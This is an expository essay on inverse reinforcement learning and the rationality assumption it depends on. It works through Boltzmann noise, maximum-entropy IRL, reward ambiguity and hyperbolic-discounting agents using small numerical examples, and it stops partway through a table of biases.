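# Inverse reinforcement learning and the assumption of rationality

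## What inverse reinforcement learning infers, and why it needs a model of the agent

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent, such as a driver, a shopper or a mouse in a maze, wants from what it does. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to each action the agent could take in each situation, based on how much the agent wants it. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe IRL as both a problem and a class of methods for solving it. Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that the two fields have arrived at similar mathematics.

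An agent's actions depend both on what it wants and on how it turns those wants into actions, which people often do badly. To infer the wants from the actions, an observer has to assume something about that process.

### From wants to behaviour, and back

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Suppose a woman eats at the same canteen every day and chooses between two actions, cake and salad. She arrives in one of two states, fresh or sluggish. The transition probabilities connect today's action to tomorrow's state. In this example, cake leaves her sluggish the next day half the time, and salad never does. She values cake at 3 and salad at 1, and being sluggish lowers either value by 5. Her reward function is therefore 3 for cake and 1 for salad on a fresh day, and −2 for cake and −4 for salad on a sluggish day. "Markov" means that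 tomorrow's state depends only on today's state and action, not on earlier days.

She also has to weigh today against tomorrow. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, does this: a reward tomorrow counts γ times as much as the same reward today, a reward the day after counts γ² times as much, and so on. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what it leads to:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

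Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in state s′, and V(s′) is the value of acting optimally from there. Compared with salad, cake gains her 2 today and loses her half of 5, or 2.5, tomorrow on average, so its value minus salad's is 2 − 2.5γ. With γ = 0.9 the difference is −0.25, and she should eat salad every day. With γ = 0.5 it is +0.75, and she should eat cake, even though her enjoyment of the food is the same in both cases.

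A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in each state, or the probability of each action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. This works very well when the reward is easy to state. In chess, the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Rawat and Rust recount that programs given this reward learned to beat the best human players by playing against themselves.

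IRL works in the opposite direction, inferring the reward function from the agent's behaviour. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed the idea in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) then presented three algorithms. The observer knows the whole MDP except for the reward function, and has the agent's behaviour either as a complete policy or, more realistically, as a finite set of recorded sequences of states and actions. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes this behaviour as "observed, optimal behavior". This assumes that the agent acts optimally, and much of the later disagreement is about what should replace that assumption.

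### Why anyone wants the reward and not a copy of the behaviour

Ramachandran and Amir, who gave IRL a Bayesian form in 2007, mention two uses for it. One is preference elicitation, where knowing the rewards is itself the goal, and the other, more practical use is learning a skill from an expert. A skill can also be learned by copying the expert directly. Behavioural cloning does this by treating the expert's recorded states and actions as labelled examples and fitting a model that predicts the action from the state. It needs no theory of what the expert is trying to achieve. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list simplicity as an advantage of this method, and list the limited set of states in the training data and a lack of robustness when conditions change as disadvantages.

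*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts copying an expert's behaviour with inferring the expert's reward, using the example of an expert who supplies routes through a city. If a bridge closes, a copy of those routes is of little help, but someone who knows how the expert trades time against tolls and traffic can plan a new one. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment by Fu and colleagues that shows how large the difference can be. A simulated four-legged "ant" trained to match the expert's pattern of behaviour failed completely when the researchers disabled two of its legs, while an ant trained on a recovered reward learned a new crawling gait.

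The economists' reasons are much the same. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past data could hardly show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences and used them to compute how owners would behave under other tax rates. They concluded that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel would leave most citizens better off, increase revenue and reduce emissions. IRL has also worked at scale. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Barnes and colleagues fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and report improvements of 16 to 24% in route quality.

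Besides transfer to new environments, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives two reasons to prefer a reward function: people can interpret it, and an agent that has it can outperform the demonstrator (the person whose behaviour it learned from). For example, an agent that faithfully copies a mediocre driver will be no better at driving, but a better planner given the driver's goals should drive better than he does.

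But IRL's main advantage over copying depends on separating what the demonstrator wanted from what he got wrong. Suppose he keeps missing the same exit, and the observer infers that he prefers the longer route. A system that optimises the inferred reward will then take the longer route more reliably than he did.

### The planner

Armstrong and Mindermann call the link between an agent's wants and its actions a planner. A planner is a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, and it contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. "Take the lunch with the highest value" is a planner. So is "take whichever lunch is nearest the till", which returns the same policy for every reward function. The observer sees only the agent's policy π. A planner and a reward function that together produce this policy, so that p(R) = π, form a compatible planner-reward pair.

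It may look as if the planner could be left out, since the observer only cares about R. The arithmetic of inference rules this out. To judge a candidate reward function one has to know how probable the observed behaviour would be if that reward were the true one:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The sum over planners can't be computed without a probability for each planner. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) accordingly describes an IRL algorithm as inverting a model of the expert's planning. Most algorithms invert one of three models, according to *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023). Under the optimality model, the agent always takes a best action. Under Boltzmann rationality, the agent takes each action with probability proportional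 to the exponential of its value, so better actions are more likely but none is certain. Under causal entropy maximisation, the agent pursues reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. Skalse and Abate regard all three as assuming that the agent is optimal up to some noise.

The alternative to assuming a planner is to learn it from data, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) treats these as the only two options. But learning also involves assumptions. The work that Armstrong and Mindermann review either assumes that the planner is close to noisily rational or trains on examples with known rewards.

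A single choice is enough to see how much depends on this. Forget about sluggishness for a moment, so that the value of a lunch is just its reward, and suppose that the observer sees a person pick cake over salad nine times in ten. In the Boltzmann model the odds of cake against salad are exp(β × gap), where the gap is the reward of cake minus the reward of salad. The number β, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person picks what she values more. Odds of nine to one then give

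gap = ln 9 / β

If β = 1, she prefers cake by 2.20. If β = 2, she chooses more reliably, so a preference of 1.10 is enough to produce the same odds. If β = −1, she tends to pick what she wants less, so she prefers salad by 2.20. Under the optimality model, she always takes a best action, so if she sometimes eats salad, she must find the two equally good.

If the observer compares only these two lunches, changing β from 1 to 2 just changes the units of reward, and cake still has the higher reward. The size of β matters when the observer compares choices that the person makes with different degrees of care, such as lunch and a pension plan. The sign of β matters even for lunch alone, because a negative β would mean that salad has the higher reward. A negative β would be a strange description of a whole person, but it can describe an ordinary kind of choice. Plenty of people intend to eat salad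 and give way when the cake is in front of them. Observing another thousand lunches would make the nine-in-ten estimate more precise, but it would not determine the sign of β.

Observers rarely consider negative values of β. Skalse and colleagues, like most of the field, define the Boltzmann model with β above zero. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) reports that standard methods either fix the parameter in advance or estimate it jointly with the reward. Requiring β to be positive is reasonable for most purposes, but the observer assumes this rather than inferring it from the lunches.

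### What stays ambiguous even when the agent is perfectly rational

IRL has another, older and better understood ambiguity problem, which is easy to confuse with the planner problem. This ambiguity would remain even if everyone always chose perfectly and the observer knew it.

Go back to the full canteen example with γ = 0.9, and suppose that the observer knows the woman always takes the best lunch and sees her eat salad every day. Write g for how much more she enjoys cake than salad and c for what a sluggish day costs her. All the observer can conclude is that g is at most 0.45c. She may dislike cake. She may love it and dread the morning after. Ng and Russell proved the general version, which Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate: a policy π is optimal for a reward function R exactly when, for every action a,

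(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

where P_π and P_a are the tables of transition probabilities under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. In words, no single departure from the policy raises its value in any state. These are linear inequalities, so in general they carve out a whole region of reward functions and not a point.

That region always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under a constant reward, so a constant reward "explains" any behavior. Rescaling adds further ambiguity. Amin and Singh point out that an agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states behaves in every environment exactly like one with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, just as it makes no difference whether one counts money in dollars or cents. They reasonably regard this as a matter of notation.

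Shaping is less innocent. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Over a whole lifetime the additions cancel, each day's Φ(s′) against the next day's Φ(s), until only −Φ of the starting state is left. No choice of lunch can affect that, so the best policy stays the same. Set Φ to 0 for fresh and −5 for sluggish, average over what the next day may bring, and the canteen rewards become:

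| Reward function | Cake, fresh | Salad, fresh | Cake, sluggish | Salad, sluggish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 1 | −2 | −4 |
| After shaping | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

The original reward function describes a woman who loves cake but abstains because of how she would feel tomorrow, while the shaped version describes one who mildly prefers salad and does not mind being sluggish. Both women are perfectly rational and eat salad every day.

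Skalse and colleagues point out that this ambiguity is harmless as long as every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Either row of the table is good enough for choosing her lunch in this canteen. But if the canteen brings in a lighter cake that never leaves anyone sluggish, the woman in the first row switches to cake, which now gives her 3 against 1 for salad, while the woman in the second row stays with salad. Rawat and Rust note that shaped rewards lead to different choices in the same way once the transition probabilities change. This is a problem because one of the main reasons for inferring the reward was to use it in new settings.

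The lighter cake also helps, since an observer who watches her in both canteens can tell the two rows apart. Amin and Singh show that an observer who chooses the environments can remove all the ambiguity except the harmless part.

Armstrong and Mindermann stress that when the planner is unknown, watching the agent in more environments need not resolve the ambiguity. If we flip the sign of every reward and pair the result with a planner that always picks the worst option, the behaviour stays the same in this canteen, in the one with the lighter cake, and in any other. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that without assumptions about the planner, any reward function remains possible.

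Everyone in this debate accepts that people plan imperfectly, but they disagree about how an observer should account for it. The oldest approach treats mistakes as noise and represents them with a Boltzmann model. Others reply that many human mistakes are systematic, and that the model of the planner should explicitly include known biases such as impatience. A more ambitious approach tries to learn the planner and the reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no method can separate the planner from the reward using behaviour alone. They hold that the observer must add normative assumptions about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake, which no behaviour could confirm or refute. The best choice among these positions depends on how much an observer could learn from further observation, how badly a slightly wrong planner distorts the inferred reward, and where an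 observer could find the assumptions that behaviour does not supply.

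## The view that mistakes can be treated as noise

Under the optimality model, one mistake can lead the observer to infer the wrong preferences. If the woman in the canteen takes one salad by accident after a month of cake, the observer has to conclude that she likes both equally. Economists run into the same problem, which Rawat and Rust call statistical degeneracy. People in the same observed situation make different choices, and a model where everyone takes the single best action can't explain this.

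The oldest remedy is to assume that the demonstrator is nearly optimal and errs at random. The errors then tend to cancel out over many observations, so the demonstrator's preferences can be inferred. There is a fairly good case for this assumption, even though it sounds crude.

### From margins to a posterior

IRL's early methods made little use of probability. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the expert's reward was a weighted sum of known features. For a driver, the features of a route might be its travel time, tolls and number of left turns, and the weights θ measure how much each one matters to him. A learner whose routes have the same average features as the expert's earns the same average reward whatever the weights are, so it can match his performance without learning them.

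Maximum-margin planning, which Ratliff and colleagues published in 2006, searches for reward weights under which the demonstrated route beats every alternative by a margin, and it requires a larger margin over routes that differ more from the demonstrated one. This rules out the all-zero reward function, under which all routes score the same. But Ziebart, Maas and colleagues point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) that often no reward function makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. This happens when the demonstrator makes mistakes or when the model leaves out something that affects his choices.

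In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir consider every possible reward function and estimate how probable each one is. They start with a prior, P(R), which describes how plausible each reward function is before any observation. A uniform prior suits an observer who knows nothing about the rewards. They suggest a prior concentrated near zero if most states probably carry little reward, and one with peaks at low and high rewards for tasks with a goal.

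The likelihood comes next, and this is where the noise enters:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′))

Here Q*(s, a) is the value of action a, as before, and the sum runs over all the actions available in state s. Ramachandran and Amir describe β as the observer's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. They also assume that the expert is pursuing the reward, as opposed to exploring, and that his policy stays the same over time. These assumptions allow them to multiply the probabilities of separate observations, and Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

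P(R | observations) ∝ P(R) × Π P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R)

For lunches without sluggishness, suppose β = 1 and there are two candidates: cake is worth 1 more than salad, or salad is worth 1 more than cake. Each cake lunch multiplies the odds in favour of the first candidate by e, about 2.7, and each salad divides them by e. After nine cakes and one salad, an observer who started at even odds favours the first candidate by e⁸, or about 3,000 to 1. The optimality model would have ruled out both candidates.

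Ng and Russell's original method is a special case of the Bayesian method. It returns the most probable reward function under one particular prior, when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. Ramachandran and Amir compared the two methods on randomly generated MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states. One simulated expert had learned by trial and error but stopped before reaching the best policy. Another planned a fixed number of steps ahead, slightly fewer than the task required. For both experts, the Bayesian method came substantially closer to the true rewards and produced better policies. The result for the short-sighted expert is more interesting because its errors weren't random, but it was only slightly short-sighted, and Ng and Russell's method assumed no errors at all.

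Random mistakes also carry information. Once β is fixed, an observer can infer how strong a Boltzmann-rational person's preference is from how often she errs. He can infer only which action someone prefers if she never errs. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) formalizes this contrast. If the observer assumes only that the agent's average regret shrinks towards zero as it learns, he can in general infer nothing beyond its preferred action in each state. If he assumes Boltzmann rationality, he can bound the error in the inferred rewards, given how often the agent visited each state.

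### Deriving the exponential

Ramachandran and Amir chose the exponential partly because it "is easy to reason with". Ziebart and colleagues derive it, starting from Abbeel and Ng's requirement that average features match. They note that many different distributions over routes satisfy this requirement.

Suppose a driver can choose between three routes with zero, one and two left turns, and his recorded trips average half a left turn. He might split his trips evenly between the first two routes, or take the first route three times in four and the third otherwise. Either guess would mean that he never takes one of the routes, which the average doesn't support.

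The principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957, is to choose the most spread-out distribution that fits the constraints. Write ζ for a route, f(ζ) for its features and f̃ for the average features of the recorded trips. The task is to maximise the entropy −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1. Attaching a multiplier θ to the features and μ to the total probability gives

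L = −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ) + θ·(Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) − f̃) + μ(Σ P(ζ) − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) is zero:

−ln P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + μ = 0

Solving for P(ζ), and choosing μ so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(ζ)) over all routes. If θ·f(ζ) is the reward of a route, this is the Boltzmann model applied to whole routes, with β folded into the weights. In the example, the three routes get probabilities of 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%, and the weight on a left turn comes out at −0.83.

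Ziebart and colleagues fit the weights to data by raising a feature's weight while the demonstrator shows more of that feature than the model predicts, and lowering it while he shows less. When the demonstrated and predicted amounts match for every feature, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies, so the learner does as well as the demonstrator whatever the true weights on those features are.

The derivation shows only that the exponential adds nothing to the matched averages as a description of the driver's behaviour. The multiplier θ is whatever number makes the averages agree, and interpreting it as what the driver wants is a further assumption.

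Applying the exponential to whole routes also gives different predictions from Ramachandran and Amir's method of applying it to one action at a time. Ziebart and colleagues use the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. The route-level model gives each route a probability of one third. In the action-level model, the driver first chooses between the two roads with equal probability, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. These action-level probabilities can change on the return trip, even though the routes are the same. A weakness of the route-level model is that when actions have uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues need an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour.

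Economists derived the same formula without assuming that anyone makes mistakes. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the agent always takes the best action, but only she can see part of her reward. On some days the salad has a dressing she likes, or she has a cold and wants something sweet. If these hidden shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), an outsider cannot distinguish her choices from Boltzmann choices, with a β that falls as the shocks grow. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) applies this interpretation to drivers and shows that maximum entropy IRL is a special case of it. Rawat and Rust also cite Matějka and McKay, who derive the formula for a single choice by an agent who loses some reward when she gathers information about her options.

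A defender of the Boltzmann model can treat the noise as slips, hidden reasons, limited attention, or their own refusal to guess at the cause, without believing that people choose at random.

### Taxi routes and moving dots

Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving over twelve weeks. They divided the data into about 13,000 trips and modeled the road network as an MDP, with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions at intersections as actions. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles on interstates and number of hard left turns. After discarding roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, they trained each model on a fifth of the rest and tested it on the other 7,403. Each model had to predict a trip's route from its origin and destination.

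| Model | Average share of route distance matched | Trips with at least 90% of distance matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann over single actions | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum entropy model's lead was statistically significant at the 1% level on every measure. Its weights also make sense to a human reader; converted into time, for instance, they include a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for each additional road segment. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used the same drivers' data in a companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, to predict the next turn at an intersection and the destination of a half-finished trip.

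These results support the noise view, since both models with random errors outperformed the maximum-margin model. But they only test prediction. Nobody asked the taxi drivers what they cared about, so there was nothing to check the weights against. Discarding trips that went in circles also probably removed some of the driving that a near-optimal model would have explained worst.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, asked whether people use something like the Boltzmann model when they infer someone else's goal. Sixteen participants watched animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals and a wall, which sometimes had a gap in it. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The researchers compared the ratings for 99 animations with predictions calculated using Bayes' rule, based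 on the assumption that the dot takes roughly the shortest path, with Boltzmann noise.

The model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.97 when the dot could occasionally change its goal, and at 0.82 when it had a single fixed goal. A crude rule, that the dot's goal is whatever it last moved towards, reached 0.96, so this experiment alone doesn't show that people need a planning model. In a second experiment, another sixteen participants saw a longer stretch of the path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. The correlations were 0.95 for changing goals, 0.91 for the crude rule and only 0.57 for a fixed goal.

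Defenders can say that people are good at reading one another, so a model that reproduces their judgements has probably captured something real and may be good enough for a machine to use. But these experiments show only how observers interpret a moving dot. They don't show whether people choose in the way observers assume.

The best-fitting values of β in the first experiment count against the noise view. They were 0.5 for the fixed-goal model and 2 for the changing-goal model, and a lower β means a noisier agent. The fixed-goal model could explain a detour only as noise, so it fitted best with a lower β. Once the researchers allowed for changes of goal, they could explain much of the apparent randomness.

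### The assumption in current methods

Most recent work still relies on the same model. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "the standard Boltzmann rationality model" and uses it to choose which demonstrations to ask for next. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025) treat the reward itself as random because, for example, dopamine signals in animals vary from trial to trial. They fit the whole distribution of the expert's total reward, whereas earlier methods fit only its average, and they apply this to the behaviour of animals and simulated robots. Their objective still includes the entropy bonus from maximum entropy IRL, so the method models the demonstrator's reward in much more detail than his mistakes.

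### Ninety doughnuts

Suppose a dieter wants to avoid doughnuts. She walks past a bakery on 100 days, and on 90 of them she gives in and buys a doughnut. An observer who knows only about the purchases applies the Boltzmann model with β = 1.

Let r be the reward of buying a doughnut minus the reward of abstaining. If r = +ln 9, she wants doughnuts, and the model gives a purchase a probability of 0.9. If r = −ln 9, she wants to abstain just as strongly, and a purchase has a probability of 0.1. The difference between the two log-likelihoods is

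(90 ln 0.9 + 10 ln 0.1) − (90 ln 0.1 + 10 ln 0.9) = 80 ln 9 ≈ 176

in favour of "wants doughnuts". As odds, that is about 10⁷⁶ to 1. A prior belief in her diet wouldn't help for long. An observer who began a million to one convinced that she wanted to abstain would have changed his mind after eight doughnuts and one abstention. With 1,000 days of the same behaviour, the log-likelihood ratio would be about 1,758. More data makes the observer more certain of the wrong answer.

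Under the Boltzmann model with a positive β, the better of two options always has a probability above one half. Random errors can therefore bring someone close to choosing each option half the time, but they can't make her act against her own preference nine times in ten. A different positive β doesn't help, since that only rescales r.

Treating the noise as economists do, as hidden shocks, doesn't make the inference valid. The shocks have to average zero and be independent from one day to the next. Rawat and Rust describe the independence assumption as restrictive and driven by computational convenience. The smell of the bakery pushes the dieter in the same direction every morning, and the constant part of that push is counted in the estimated reward as a liking for doughnuts.

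*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* makes the related criticism that the Boltzmann model doesn't capture human bounded rationality, because a perfectly Boltzmann agent would have to know the exact value of every action. Such an agent would make mistakes only when choosing an action, but people also make mistakes earlier, in their beliefs and planning.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. They warn that a model might predict such a person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what he values. The same problem arises with the dieter. With r = +ln 9, the model correctly predicts that she will buy a doughnut on 90% of days, so it would get a perfect score on a test like the one on the Pittsburgh taxi data.

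### Whether the model is good enough for its use

The natural reply is that every model is wrong somewhere, and this one only has to be good enough where it is used. A baker who wants to know how many doughnuts to fry can use the inferred reward without considering whether the dieter regrets eating them. Cab drivers are experienced, have a clear goal and find out quickly when a route is slow, so their errors are probably small and vary in direction. Route choice is also where IRL has had its largest published application, possibly for these reasons.

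Rawat and Rust cite similar results from economics, which show that certain predictions about new policies are the same whichever of the competing reward functions the analyst picks. These results assume a rational agent, so they support the reply only by analogy. Skalse and Abate have studied mathematically how much error a slightly wrong model of the agent introduces into the inferred reward.

I think the reply is right about prediction and imitation. Even for the dieter, a system that matches her average behaviour will buy a doughnut on 90 days in 100 and satisfy her true preferences exactly as well as she does. But a system that *optimises* the inferred reward will buy one on all 100 days. If abstaining is really worth ln 9 more to her each day than buying a doughnut, her own lapses lose her about 198 units of reward over the 100 days, and the system's purchases would lose her about 220.

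So the noise model fails for the dieter when a system tries to do better than she does, and doing better than the person was one of the main reasons for inferring a reward instead of copying behaviour. It is therefore crucial to know whether a domain is more like taxi driving or more like dieting. The model fits the dieter's behaviour perfectly, so the fit to the data can't show which it is, and somebody has to know this from another source.

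## The view that known biases should be written into the model

The dieter's purchases fit two explanations equally well: she likes doughnuts, or she gives in to them against her own wishes. But psychologists and economists have studied such lapses for decades and can describe them fairly precisely. An observer could use their findings by writing the form of a known bias into the planner by hand, then inferring its strength together with the reward.

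### Hyperbolic discounting

The usual example is impatience. Someone who discounts hyperbolically values a delayed reward at

value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

where k measures how impatient she is. With k = 0.2 per day, $100 now is worth 100 to her and $110 tomorrow is worth 110/1.2, or 91.7, so she takes the $100. Move both offers thirty days into the future and the order reverses: the $100 is worth 14.3 and the $110 is worth 15.3, so she plans to wait the extra day. When the thirtieth day comes she changes her mind and takes the $100.

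The discount factor γ from the canteen example can't produce this. Each day of waiting multiplies the value by γ, so the later $110 is worth 1.1γ times as much as the $100, however far off both are.

These changes of mind are useful to an observer. Suppose he watches someone choose between a small prize and a larger one that comes later, and he knows neither k nor the ratio ρ between what the two prizes are worth to her. When the larger prize comes one day after the smaller, she plans to wait for it until the smaller one is five days away, and then switches. When it comes two days after, she switches at fifteen days. The prizes are equally attractive at the moment she switches, so

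1 + 6k = ρ(1 + 5k)

1 + 17k = ρ(1 + 15k)

The only solution with k above zero is k = 0.2 and ρ = 1.1. Two changes of mind are enough to recover both her impatience and her preference if her discounting follows this curve. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) takes the same approach to decisions in continuous time, estimating the parameters of a chosen discount function from decision data.

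The curve may not always describe a bias. The same paper mentions a widely adopted theory that hyperbolic discounting is a sensible response to risk. Suppose a second woman faces the same choices, but the money might disappear before she gets it, at a constant daily rate that she doesn't know. If her beliefs about the rate follow an exponential distribution with mean k, then averaging over the possible rates gives exactly 1/(1 + k × delay). Today she makes the same choices as the impatient woman, but on day 30 they differ. If the $100 is still on offer then, the second woman has learned that the risk is probably low, about 3% a day, so she values the next day's $110 at about $107 and waits as planned. An observer therefore has to see whether people stick to their plans before calling the curve a bias.

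### Naive and sophisticated agents

Someone whose preferences will change also needs a way to plan for her future choices. Evans and colleagues borrow two kinds of agent from economics. A naive agent assumes that she will later value things as she does now, while a sophisticated agent correctly predicts how her preferences will change and plans around those changes.

In their model, the expected utility of an action a, seen from a delay of d steps, is

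EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

where U is the undiscounted utility (the reward, in the language of IRL) and a′ is the action she expects to take next. The naive agent imagines choosing a′ with delay d + 1, as if she were still looking at it from today. The sophisticated agent imagines choosing it with delay 0, which is how she will in fact choose when she gets there. Otherwise the two agents are identical.

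*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) uses a simpler kind of impatience, in which any cost that falls today feels b times as large as it is. In its example, the agent can work on Thursday night or, at c times the cost, on Friday night. If c is less than b, both types of agent put the work off.

The naive and sophisticated agents behave differently if the example also includes Wednesday night. Suppose b = 2 and the true cost of the work is 1 on Wednesday, 1.5 on Thursday and 2.25 on Friday. On Wednesday the work feels like 2, so the naive agent plans to do it on Thursday for 1.5. On Thursday it feels like 3, so she puts it off until Friday, when the true cost is 2.25. The sophisticated agent foresees on Wednesday that she would put the work off again on Thursday. She works on Wednesday because 2 is better than the 2.25 she expects on Friday.

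### Alice, Beth and the doughnut shop

Evans and colleagues built these agents into a preference-inference method and tried it in a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice, who is naive, sets off by the shortest route to the cafe. This takes her past the second doughnut shop, and she goes in. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she avoids the shop by taking a longer route to the cafe.

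Each restaurant has an immediate utility, received on arrival, and a delayed one, received a step later, so the model can represent food that is tempting now and regrettable afterwards. Inference from Alice's path can be illustrated with invented numbers. Let k = 1 per step. A doughnut gives 6 on arrival and −4 a step later, for a total of 2. The cafe gives x on arrival and x a step later. The two doughnut shops are five and six steps away, and the cafe is eight.

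At the start, the nearer shop is worth 6/6 − 4/7 = 0.43 to Alice and the cafe is worth x/9 + x/10. She sets out for the cafe, so x must be above 2.03. When she is one step from the second shop, a doughnut there is worth 6/2 − 4/3 = 1.67 and the cafe, now three steps away, is worth x/4 + x/5. She goes into the shop, so x must be below 3.70. The cafe's total utility is therefore between about 4.1 and 7.4, compared with 2 for the doughnut, so the observer can conclude that Alice would rather have eaten at the cafe even though she ate a doughnut.

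The full method gives a less certain answer than this arithmetic, because it also has to infer everything the arithmetic took as given. The model describes an agent by her utilities, her beliefs about which restaurants are open, her type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), the discount rate k and a noise parameter. The noise is Boltzmann noise, so the method has to weigh bias against randomness when explaining what she does. Evans and colleagues put uniform priors on all of these, wrote the agents as short computer programs, and computed the posterior by enumerating a grid of possible values.

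From Alice's path, the model infers that either the noise is very high or she is naive. If she is naive, it infers that she likes the cafe more than doughnuts, but not too much more. If the noodle shop turns out to be closed, another possible explanation for Beth's path is that she was heading there without knowing this and settled for the cafe. Her path suggests that she likes noodles if she believed the shop was open, but it is uninformative about noodles if she knew it was closed.

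In a third case, the same agent eats doughnuts in two episodes and takes Beth's detour to the cafe in another. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, and a higher one if the observer initially thinks high noise is unlikely. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts, because she chose them more often, and has to treat the detour as noise.

Alice and Beth aren't real, so it is hard to say whether 0.59 is a good answer. Evans and colleagues used human judges as the standard, reasoning that people are practised at inferring preferences in everyday situations.

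In the first experiment, 120 people saw one of the two paths after two earlier episodes that suggested the agent liked the cafe. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it. In the second experiment, the judges saw no earlier episodes and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's path and 40 for Beth's. They mentioned false beliefs or simple preferences more often than temptation. The model's three most plausible explanations in each case matched theirs, and it also ranked temptation below the other two. As the arithmetic above suggests, temptation explains a path only when the utilities fall within a narrow band.

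In the last experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes, and 54% of the answers favoured the cafe. This is close to the model's 0.59, but the 95% interval was plus or minus seven points, so the result is also consistent with an even split. Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative to human judgement as a priority. That seems right, because the judges and the model could easily make the same mistake.

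The gridworld also gives the observer more evidence than the bakery did. Alice's walk towards the cafe and Beth's detour show what they wanted before they were tempted, whereas the dieter's record contains only purchases. Suppose a doughnut gives her some pleasure at once and some harm ten days later, and k is 0.2 per day, so she counts only a third of the harm when she decides. With β = 1, buying on 90% of days means that the pleasure minus a third of the harm equals ln 9. A pleasure of 2.5 and a harm of 0.9 satisfy this, but so do a pleasure of 6 and a harm of 11.4. She is right to buy doughnuts in the first case and wrong in the second. Writing the bias into the model allows the correct answer, which the noise model ruled out, but the observer still needs evidence like a detour around the bakery to tell the two cases apart.

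### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

Hyperbolic discounting is only one bias, and Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, wanted to cover many of them in a common form. They started from the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state by looking one step ahead:

V(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

A rational planner applies this rule repeatedly until the values stop changing, and then takes the best action in each state. Changing one part of the rule gives a planner with a particular bias.

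| Part changed | Bias | What the biased person does |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum | Boltzmann noise | Picks better actions more often, but not always |
| The probabilities | Illusion of control | Treats likely outcomes as nearly certain |
| The probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the chance of good or bad outcomes |
| The rewards | Prospect bias | Becomes less sensitive as gains and losses grow, and weighs losses differently from gains |
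| The sum of present and future reward | Extremal | Cares about the best moment more than the total |
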